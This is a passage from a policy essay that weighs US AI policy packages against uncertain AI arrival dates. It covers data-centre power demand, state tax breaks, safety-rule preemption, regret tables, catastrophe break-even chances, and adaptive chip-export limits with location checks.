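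Courts can also undo a contract. In the 1970s, 88 utilities in the American Northwest promised to pay for two nuclear plants whether or not the plants ever produced power. Demand grew far more slowly than forecast, and the builder abandoned both plants in 1982. A year later the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities lacked the authority to make that promise, and the builder defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, so investors lost the money. In South Carolina, by contrast, customers had already paid about $2 billion towards two reactors through their bills when the companies gave up on them in 2017.

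### How much power to build

Data centres use 4–5% of US electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, puts their share in 2030 at 9–17%. The low figure assumes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by then. The middle figure, 13%, assumes all projects under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning are running. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects 9.5–15%, with a central estimate of 11.8% (Marshall, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026).

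EPRI's range depends on how many planned projects companies finish, and many requests to connect to the Texas grid are speculative or duplicate other requests. The requests add up to about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% are for data centres. A deposit large enough to deter people who only want a place in the queue would improve the forecasts and protect other customers.

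The gap between EPRI's low and high figures is 8% of US electricity, or roughly 40 GW running around the clock. If utilities built for the high figure and demand only reached the low one, the unused power assets would cost about $6 billion a year, at $150 million per gigawatt. Americans spend around $500 billion a year on electricity, so the national bill would rise by a little over 1%. Bills would rise much more in places where data centres cluster, such as northern Virginia.

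Demand that does arrive affects bills too. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the capacity auction for 2025–26 to data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity use grew fastest from 2019 to 2024 tended to see prices fall after inflation, because fixed costs were spread over more sales. Both findings can hold because new customers help cover fixed costs where a utility has spare capacity, but raise prices where power plants are scarce. If demand arrives late, customers instead pay for capacity that hardly anyone uses.

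If transformative AI arrives late, other customers might use the grid capacity built for it. Electric cars, heat pumps and factories all need grid capacity, and they would have ten years to use the surplus. Chips left idle in 2028 have no such second use by 2038.

### The boom, and what a reversal would cost

Public support comes on top of a private investment boom. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American companies to finish 183 GW of data centres by 2032 and to invest about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. Five large technology companies will make more than $800 billion of capital investments in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, which spread the risk to investors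 who may not know how much of it they hold.

The effect on the economy so far is much smaller than the spending. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, ran the boom through the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that data centre investment above its earlier trend has reached 1.3% of GDP but has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves:

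domestic part = 1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The rise in share prices that came with the boom makes households richer and more willing to spend, and the gain is about 0.6% when this effect is included. Van Nieuwerburgh has told Columbia Business School that the United States would basically be in recession without data centres. That is hard to reconcile with Furman's figures, which account for imports and for the higher interest rates that strong demand brings. Excluding data centres and the equipment in them, private investment fell from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP, so the boom may have drawn some money and workers away from other projects.

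Share prices began to fall this autumn. Nvidia has lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak, ABC News reports. The fall shows how quickly half of Furman's 0.6% could disappear, though it doesn't show that AI will be late, because investors also worry about debt and interest rates. In Furman's simulation, if the building boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. A wave of defaults among lenders could make the slowdown worse.

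Most AI building would happen with or without public support, so little of it counts towards the policy's payoff. While private money is plentiful, public loans add little to what companies build. They matter most when private lenders pull back, which is also when borrowers are most likely to default. Suppose the government lends $50 billion and transformative AI arrives late. If borrowers default on 30% of that money and the government recovers half of what they owe, it loses $7.5 billion. In a boom, it would have earned only interest.

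### Earlier booms

Overbuilt infrastructure can still become useful, as it did after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, used only a few per cent of its capacity in the early 2000s, and in many cases went bankrupt, but the fibre later carried cheap video and cloud services. An AI campus leaves less of lasting use, because two-thirds of its cost is in chips that will be obsolete. Its power plant and grid link are the nearest equivalent to the fibre.

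Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur studied China's subsidies for shipbuilding from 2006. The subsidies greatly raised investment and China's share of the world market, but they left many shipyards idle and split the industry among too many small firms. Subsidies for new firms were the most wasteful. The gain in market share could justify the support for production and investment, which would have worked better if the government had aimed it at more productive yards and spent more in slumps than in booms. American support for data centres instead rises in booms, because a tax break costs the government most when companies are buying most.

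China has also overbuilt AI data centres. Local governments backed hundreds of them in 2023 and 2024, and in March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Many of the sites were in remote regions, which suited training models, but customers wanted quick answers from existing ones. Officials had based subsidies on the number of chips installed, with too little regard for what customers would use.

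### Tax relief

Federal tax law since July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. Most states also offer sales-tax exemptions for data centers, and these exemptions have cost more than legislators expected. When Texas created its exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million in revenue over a two-year budget cycle. The loss could exceed $3 billion in the 2028–29 cycle (Gainey 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). Georgia raised its estimate of lost revenue for 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed.

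States have started to withdraw tax incentives for data centres. In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with these incentives considered cutting them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Governors in Ohio, Illinois, Nebraska and Massachusetts have paused or ended theirs. Virginia kept its exemption but introduced the first statewide tax on the electricity data centres use (Taylor, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, 2026). Repeal could add 7% or more to the cost of a project (Collins, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, 2026).

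The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that the exemptions are not subsidies, because states normally exempt business equipment from sales tax. The principle is sound, since a tax on equipment ends up hidden in the price of whatever the equipment makes. But states still have to replace the lost revenue, and the amounts are much larger than legislators approved.

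State tax exemptions for data centres may benefit individual states, but the national gain is small. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment by companies using the state's exemption wouldn't have come to Virginia without it. But if nearly every state offers an exemption, most exemptions only move data centres from one state to another. The Carnegie Endowment uses a model of data centre costs to make a stronger case for public support, arguing that if support keeps data centres in democracies, democracies will have a better chance of controlling transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2037, though, chips bought with public support in 2027 would add nothing to that chance.

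A 7% sales tax on the $28 billion of computing equipment in a 1 GW campus would raise about $2 billion. A state that exempts the equipment forgoes that revenue, and forgoes it again each time the owner replaces the equipment. If building stops because AI is late, the losses stop too. Legislators can limit the losses further by exempting only the first purchase, as Washington State did when it ended its tax break on replacement servers.

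### Safety rules

Removing safety rules costs the government little and creates nothing of lasting use, so it needs to be assessed separately from public support for AI building. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so California's 2025 law, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

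Congress has been considering bills that would replace state AI rules with federal ones rather than simply deregulate. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a version that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

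Rules of this kind cost developers little money. A company that employed 100 people on compliance at $500,000 each would spend $50 million a year, or about 0.1% of the price of a 1 GW campus. Delay is a more serious problem. A review that held back every new model by two months could use up a quarter of an eight-month American lead, which might matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2037, the government can drop the review in 2035, and dropping it ten years earlier would only give slightly earlier access to each model released in between.

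The harm from weak safeguards accumulates every year, much as lost sales do under chip controls. AI can help people break into computer networks without transforming the economy. An accident could also turn the public against the technology. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Nuclear power is the usual example of such a backlash, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand slowed. Public opposition to AI has so far centred on its use of electricity, water and land, which lighter safety rules would not address.

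If transformative AI arrives late, the best argument for deregulation is that slow adoption becomes the main loss. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity is still small. If existing AI could raise output by 3% once firms used it fully, each year of delay would cost the United States about $1 trillion, far more than any stranded power plant. Regulation can cause losses of this kind. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that Europe's 2018 privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the number of new ones, although the law also brought privacy benefits that the study didn't set out to measure.

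The argument is right about the size of the payoff, but it applies to rules on using AI, such as hospital licensing or liability for an automated decision. The House draft would limit state laws on developing models, so it would not make AI easier for a hospital to adopt. A developer's duty to report incidents doesn't stop an accountant from using the product, and may reassure a cautious buyer. To combine safety with adoption, Fist and colleagues ask that safety measures target only activities that could cause serious, irreversible harm and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI.

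### Scores for the three versions

*Broad deregulation with public backing* combines faster permits and grid connection with public land, loans and tax relief. It also bars state AI laws without replacing them with comparable federal safety rules. *Narrow permit and grid reform* speeds up reviews and connections, and requires developers to pay for the power infrastructure they request. *No change* keeps the rules as they stood before the Action Plan and scores 0.

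| Effect of broad deregulation | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster building | +3 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Fewer delays for developers and users | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Weaker safeguards and lost trust | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Public losses and higher bills | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **Total** | **+3** | **+3** | **−2** | **−3** |

| Effect of narrow reform | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
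|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster building | +1 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Grid capacity that others can use | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Unrecovered costs and local damage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+2** | **+1** | **+1** |

Faster building helps most in the middle scenario. Before 2030, chips are scarce and makers of large gas turbines are booked to the end of the decade, so faster permits often don't get data centres built sooner. Public loans and land help a few projects finish in time, which explains the broad version's extra points. In the late scenarios, the power assets outlast the chips. Public losses are heaviest where copying is easy, because rivals drive down the prices that borrowers were counting on to repay their loans.

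| Version | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad deregulation with public backing | +3 (−3 to +6) | +3 (−3 to +6) | −2 (−5 to +2) | −3 (−6 to +1) |
| Narrow permit and grid reform | +1 (0 to +3) | +2 (0 to +4) | +1 (−1 to +2) | +1 (−1 to +2) |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards row is the least certain. An analyst who thinks a rushed developer could lose control of a transformative system should score it far below −2, and the broad version would then lose its advantage in the scenario it was meant for. Someone persuaded by the adoption argument would add about two points to the second row in both late columns, which would raise the broad version to 0 and −1. The narrow version's late scores depend on the contracts, and they fall to about 0 if utilities keep putting the cost of new plants into everyone's rates.

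## Filling in the regret table and testing it

A government adopts its chip, equipment, investment and building policies together, so it has to compare whole packages. Three packages cover the main choices. The *all-out race* uses the most forceful version of each policy. The *hedged package* uses the moderate version of each. *Open trade with light support* drops the controls and restrictions and keeps only narrow permit and grid reform.

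All the scores are judgements, and so is everything calculated from them. RAND's robust decision making method would use thousands of simulated futures instead, but *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds no such modelling of AI policy. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which judgements affect the choice of policy.

### From single scores to packages

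| Part | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | +6 | +3 | −2 | −4 |
| Countrywide equipment controls | 0 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Broad investment ban | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Broad deregulation with public backing | +3 | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| **All-out race, sum** | **+11** | **+10** | **−5** | **−13** |
| Sell older chips on conditions | +3 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
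| Targeted equipment controls | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Narrow investment ban with notification | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow permit and grid reform | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Hedged package, sum** | **+6** | **+7** | **+3** | **−1** |

Open trade has only one part, so it scores the same as narrow reform: +1, +2, +1 and +1.

Simple addition goes wrong where the parts affect each other. The sums of +11 and −13 even fall outside the scale.

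Chip denial, equipment controls and the investment ban all earn points for weakening China's AI developers before 2036, so adding their scores counts some of the same advantage more than once. The race package therefore loses 2 points in the early and middle scenarios, and the hedged package loses 1.

In the late and easy-to-copy scenario, the race's harms overlap too. The −2 for stronger Chinese chipmakers and the −2 for stronger toolmakers largely reflect one industry winning foreign customers, so the package's score rises by 2 points. It rises by another point because Beijing can't hurt Nvidia by telling companies to avoid its chips if Washington already bans the sale, and by one more because cheap Chinese competition also causes part of the public losses on data centre loans.

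Strict chip rules also hinder the spread of American systems abroad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the US Action Plan calls for both exporting complete American AI systems to allies and enforcing compute controls more strongly. These aims conflict when a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia needs a licence for the chips that would run the American system.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Washington's June order on Anthropic's models added to foreign buyers' doubts, although the more widely used model was available abroad again by July 1. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that limits on chips and uncertain access to American models may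 have made models that users can run themselves more valuable. Chinese models' low prices would attract buyers anyway, so the race loses only 1 point for this, in every scenario except the early one.

| | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race, sum | +11 | +10 | −5 | −13 |
| Overlap between parts | −2 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Slower spread of American systems | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
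| **All-out race, payoff** | **+9** | **+7** | **−6** | **−10** |
| Hedged package, sum | +6 | +7 | +3 | −1 |
| Overlap between parts | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hedged package, payoff** | **+5** | **+6** | **+3** | **−1** |
| **Open trade, payoff** | **+1** | **+2** | **+1** | **+1** |

### Regrets

The best payoffs in the four scenarios are 9, 7, 3 and 1. A package's regret in each scenario is the best payoff minus its own. If AI comes late and is easy to copy, for example, the race's regret is 1 − (−10) = 11. Having no policy scores 0 in every scenario and open trade always scores higher, so "no policy" can be left out.

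| Package | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Hedged package | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Open trade | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The hedged package is the best choice under minimax regret. The race's payoff of −10 may be too low, but raising it to −5 would still leave the race with a maximum regret of 9, which comes from the other late scenario.

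Expected regret needs probabilities. Let *L* be the chance of late arrival. Suppose that hard and easy copying are equally likely, which roughly matches the split in the Council on Foreign Relations survey, and that early and middle arrival are equally likely too. Then:

- all-out race: (1 − *L*) × (0 + 0)/2 + *L* × (9 + 11)/2 = 10*L*
- hedged package: (1 − *L*) × (4 + 1)/2 + *L* × (0 + 2)/2 = 2.5 − 1.5*L*
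- open trade: (1 − *L*) × (8 + 5)/2 + *L* × (2 + 0)/2 = 6.5 − 5.5*L*

| Chance of late arrival | All-out race | Hedged package | Open trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The race has lower expected regret than the hedged package only if 10*L* < 2.5 − 1.5*L*, which means *L* must be below 2.5/11.5, or about 22%. Open trade has the lowest expected regret only if late arrival with easy copying is more likely than all the other scenarios together.

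### What changes the ranking

The race beats the hedged package by 4 points if AI arrives early and by 1 in the middle scenario, but loses by 9 in both late scenarios. Because the loss is the same in both, the dispute over how easily rivals can copy doesn't affect the choice between these two policies. The split between early and middle arrival matters more. If AI arriving before 2036 were certain to arrive early, the race would be the better choice as long as the chance of late arrival was below 31%. If it were certain to arrive between 2030 and 2035, that threshold would drop to 10%.

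Informed estimates fall on both sides of these figures. Ord's median of 2038 implies a chance of late arrival above 50%. The expert panel's answers from the spring imply at least 30%, while Kokotajlo's latest views probably imply less than 22%.

The next table changes one uncertain score at a time, keeping the even splits and letting no package score above +10.

| Change | Race wins if the chance of late arrival is below |
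|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Denial scores +9 if AI is early | 25% |
| Denial scores only +2 if AI is early, and conditional sales +1 | 14% |
| China can keep ASML's machines running, so countrywide controls score 0 in the middle scenario | 10% |
| The servicing ban works, so they score +7 there | 31% |
| Deregulation speeds up adoption, adding 2 points in both late scenarios | 26% |
| Weaker safeguards do no harm in any scenario | 36% |
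| Weaker safeguards score −5 instead of −2 in the early and middle scenarios | The race never wins |

A supporter of the controls might argue that −6 is too low a score for the race where copying is hard. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that Chinese firms with inferior chips need more chips, more power and larger data centres to reach the same performance. If that burden lasted into the late 2030s and raised the score to −3, the threshold would rise to 25%.

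The choice therefore depends mainly on the chance of late arrival. If that chance is above 36%, the hedged package is better than the race under every change in the table. If it is below 10%, the race is better unless weakening safeguards is much more dangerous than −2 represents. Between those figures, the choice depends on details such as whether a servicing ban would work.

The results also depend on which packages are compared. If the government denies chips but keeps the moderate version of everything else, the package scores +8, +6, 0 and −4 after the same adjustments for overlap and spread. That is 1 point lower than the all-out race in the early and middle scenarios and 6 points higher in each late one. With this package included, the race has the lowest expected regret only if the chance of late arrival is below 14%. Chip denial with moderate policies has the lowest from 14% to 33%,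 and the hedged package does above 33%. The largest regret from chip denial with moderate policies is 5, just above the hedged package's 4. The case against the all-out race is therefore much stronger than the case for selling older chips.

The hedged package remains the minimax-regret choice whichever single scenario is dropped. Dropping one scenario can change a minimax-regret choice, and Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three projects and five scenarios in which dropping any scenario does so. Here, the choice changes when both late scenarios are dropped. The race then has zero regret in every remaining scenario, and those are the only scenarios that matter to someone who is sure that AI will arrive by 2035.

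### When a policy changes the odds

So far, each scenario has had the same probability whichever package the government chooses. Anderson and Zachary warn that some decisions raise the probability of the futures in which those decisions do well, and they leave such cases out of their analysis. A race package might be one of these cases, since it might bring transformative AI forward by speeding up construction and loosening safety rules.

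Once policies change the odds, regrets alone aren't enough. Let *W*(*s*) be how good scenario *s* would be with no policy, and *pₐ*(*s*) the chance of that scenario if the government chooses option *a*:

expected value of *a* = sum over *s* of *pₐ*(*s*) × [*W*(*s*) + *v*(*a*, *s*)]

If the probabilities are the same for every option, the *W* terms add the same amount to each and drop out of the comparison. If the probabilities differ, the terms stay. Suppose the race moves ten percentage points of probability from late arrival, where its average payoff is −8, to early arrival, where it is +9. Its expected payoff rises by 0.1 × 17 = 1.7 points only because the race has made the scenario in which it does well more likely. This shift leaves the country better off only if an early-AI world is itself less than 17 points worse than a late one, and analysts who disagree about that can no longer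 agree on the policy.

A policy can also change whether China races. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. As evidence, they note that secrecy and technology controls remain far below those of the nuclear arms race. Beijing's new exit controls on AI engineers weaken this evidence.

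How much this matters depends on the kind of contest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat it as one in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If so, American restraint wouldn't stop China from racing, and the race package loses nothing by provoking it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game model of the contest and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If the United States lost 2.5 points on average from provoking China in the early and middle scenarios, the race package would no longer have any advantage over the hedged package there.

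This failure shows up as a single set of probabilities applied to every row. To correct it, an analyst can ask forecasters when transformative AI would arrive and whether China would race under each policy package, then check whether the ranking of packages changes.

### Entries too large for the scale

A −10 on the scale represents a generation of following instead of leading. Human extinction or nuclear war would be far worse. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe, let alone how much racing adds to it, but it makes leaving catastrophe out of the analysis hard to defend.

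Putting it in causes a different problem. The race's advantage over the hedged package in the early scenario is 4 points. The extra chance of catastrophe that would cancel it is:

break-even chance = 4 ÷ size of the catastrophe in points

| Catastrophe scored as | Extra chance that cancels the race's early advantage |
|---|---|
| −100 | 4% |
| −1,000 | 0.4% |
| −10,000 | 0.04% |

If losing control of AI is scored at −10,000, a difference of 0.04 percentage points in its risk would outweigh everything else in the early column, and nobody can measure a difference that small. Supporters of the race can tip the table the other way by entering −10,000 for Chinese dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. With both entries in the table, the result depends on the ratio between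 two numbers that nobody knows.

One test is whether the table's scores rest on consistent assumptions. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes sense if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the same assumption makes a race likely to cause war or loss of control. An analyst who scores racing higher under early arrival for that reason must also score its risks higher. However, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would readily attack another over its AI programme, but think it might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

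There is no agreed method for such cases. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), written about pandemics, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns physics experiments with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, finds no generally accepted principles that settle every case. A workable remedy is for the government to first reject any package that noticeably raises the risk of catastrophe, then compare the rest by regret. It can publish the break-even chance for readers who would draw the line elsewhere. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

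Broad deregulation is the race policy most likely to fail that rule, since it removes state safety regulations without replacing them with comparable federal ones. Chip denial might pass.

### Who picks the scenarios

A few scenarios can determine the result of a regret analysis, as British electricity planning shows. In 2015, National Grid used five main scenarios and 14 minor ones to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme minor scenarios alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) concludes that planners must take great care to identify the two deciding scenarios and judge whether they are reasonable. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the deciding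 scenarios were.

In the package table, the early scenario and the late, easy-to-copy one play this role. A table with only those two columns gives the same largest regrets of 11, 4 and 8. A lobby that wanted the table to favor the all-out race would have to remove both late columns, perhaps by arguing that nobody serious still expects late arrival. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has better access to information than the government and a commercial interest in the result. Chip exporters have an interest too, and to make open trade the clear winner they would have to remove every column except the late, easy-to-copy one.

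An analyst can detect this by dropping scenarios one at a time, as above, and by asking who proposed the scenarios that decide the answer. A biased list is harder to produce if each side nominates one extreme scenario and an independent panel rules on whether it is credible. Anderson and Zachary also suggest requiring that no extreme scenario be more likely than the ordinary one it varies. Under that rule, late arrival with easy copying can be no more likely than late arrival with hard copying, which lowers the race's worst expected regret from 11 to 10 and leaves the hedged package's at 4.

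### Whose payoffs the table counts

The scores measure effects on the United States and count allies only through the strain on the alliance. A company's own table might also leave out the public. Omitting the public's losses on loans and power plants raises the race's threshold from 22% to 30%, which would change the choice of someone who puts the chance of late arrival at 25%.

The Dutch government sees a different table. ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales this year, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. In a quarter with €11.7 billion of sales, like the latest one, a fifth is about €2.3 billion. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the MATCH Act could end ASML's business in China entirely and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support against it, The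 Hague Insider reports. These are rough scores for the Netherlands:

| American package, scored for the Netherlands | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| Hedged package | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Open trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Netherlands shares some of the security that an American lead would bring, which limits its loss in the early scenario. But the race is its worst option in every column, so the debate over AI timelines hardly matters to it. A Dutch official who feared Chinese dominance far more than lost sales could give the race a positive score in the early scenario. If Washington gave Dutch payoffs half the weight of its own, the threshold for the race would fall from 22% to 14%.

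Policy changes also harm allies, and a table of fixed packages leaves out that harm. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that inconsistent American policies make planning deeply uncertain for supply chain partners. A toolmaker that can't tell which rules will apply in two years may hold back investment even if the strict rules never take effect.

China faces a similar bet when Washington offers chips. It can let its companies buy freely, approve some purchases on conditions, or bar purchases to protect domestic chipmakers. The payoffs below are rough scores for China, with free purchase set at zero.

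| Beijing's option | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy freely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Approve some purchases | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| Bar purchases | −3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | 3 |

Barring American chips leaves China short of compute when it would matter most if transformative AI comes early, but gives Chinese chipmakers years of customers if it comes late. Approving some purchases has the lowest maximum regret, and it is roughly what Brookings describes Beijing doing with the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser take China's reluctance to buy the better chip as the clearest sign that it isn't sprinting towards AGI. Given the table, that reluctance could also mean that Beijing wants transformative AI as much as Washington does but puts more weight on the possibility that it comes late.

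American denial takes this choice away and puts China in the bottom row. Washington wants that result if transformative AI comes early, but if it comes late, Washington will have given Chinese chipmakers the protected market that Beijing stopped short of giving them.

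## Designing hedges

The comparison of packages assumed that a government picks one and keeps it. In practice, a government will know far more about AI in 2029 than it does now, and it can write rules that change with the evidence.

A government can begin by sorting possible measures according to how much they would cost if transformative AI comes late and how easy they are to undo. Low-regret measures cost little, or pay for themselves, even in scenarios other than the one that motivated them, so the government adopts those now. It gives most of the others a trigger, an observable event named in advance that leads it to tighten, loosen or end the policy. It also sets review dates, because the evidence may change in ways the triggers don't cover.

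Since repeal doesn't undo every effect of a policy, the table also lists what would outlast it.

| Measure | Late scores (hard to copy, easy to copy) | Effects that outlast repeal | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permit and grid reform | +1, +1 | Power lines that others can use | Adopt now |
| Narrow investment ban with notification | 0, 0 | Few | Keep |
| Targeted equipment controls | +2, −1 | Some customers lost to Chinese toolmakers | Keep, and review |
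| Older chips on conditions | 0, −1 | Some customers lost to Huawei | Keep, with limits that move |
| Chip denial | −2, −4 | Many customers lost to Huawei | Hold back until a trigger |
| Countrywide equipment controls | 0, −4 | Stronger Chinese toolmakers, resentful allies | Adopt with an expiry date, or not at all |
| Broad investment ban | −1, −2 | Lost contacts and knowledge | Hold back unless allies join |
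| Broad deregulation with public backing | −2, −3 | Bad loans, lost trust | Adopt only the permit and grid parts |

Countrywide equipment controls have no trigger because they take about five years to affect Chinese AI, and few signs of transformative AI are likely to be clear that far ahead. Chip denial takes about two years, so a trigger can still help unless the evidence arrives only months before transformative AI does.

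### Limits that move and rules that expire

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales sets a fixed limit of 21,000 on a chip's total processing performance. Suppose the best American chip scores 60,000 and that figure doubles every two years. The limit is then 35% of the best chip today, about 9% in four years and about 1% in ten. Conditional sales would turn into denial without anyone choosing it. A limit that moves with the frontier avoids this:

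limit = the higher of (35% of the best American chip) and (the best chip that Chinese companies sell in volume)

The first part keeps the gap in quality constant. The second loosens the control when it stops working, because refusing to sell a chip as good as Huawei's only loses Nvidia a customer. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the government needs to limit quantity too. The January rule already caps shipments to China at half of what American customers have received, so the cap moves with American shipments.

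Somebody has to measure the frontier, and companies will try to influence the result. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that an agency should define the frontier, because it can update the definition. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out research and failed runs, so it exaggerates how outdated the threshold had become. But changing the threshold would still have required a new law.

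Location checks would make conditional sales easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering for the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose between inspections, signals from the chip and other methods, and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. In the signal method, a server at a known location contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, which is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

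The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. The objection is fair, because a smuggler who knows the inspection date can bring in chips to fill the empty racks. The bill's prospects improved on December 3, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

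Location checks should cost little if AI comes late, and Fist and colleagues expect them to allow more exports to allies, since Washington could worry less about where the chips end up. But the checks don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Thailand that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every check, so the remote-access rule has to cover that case.

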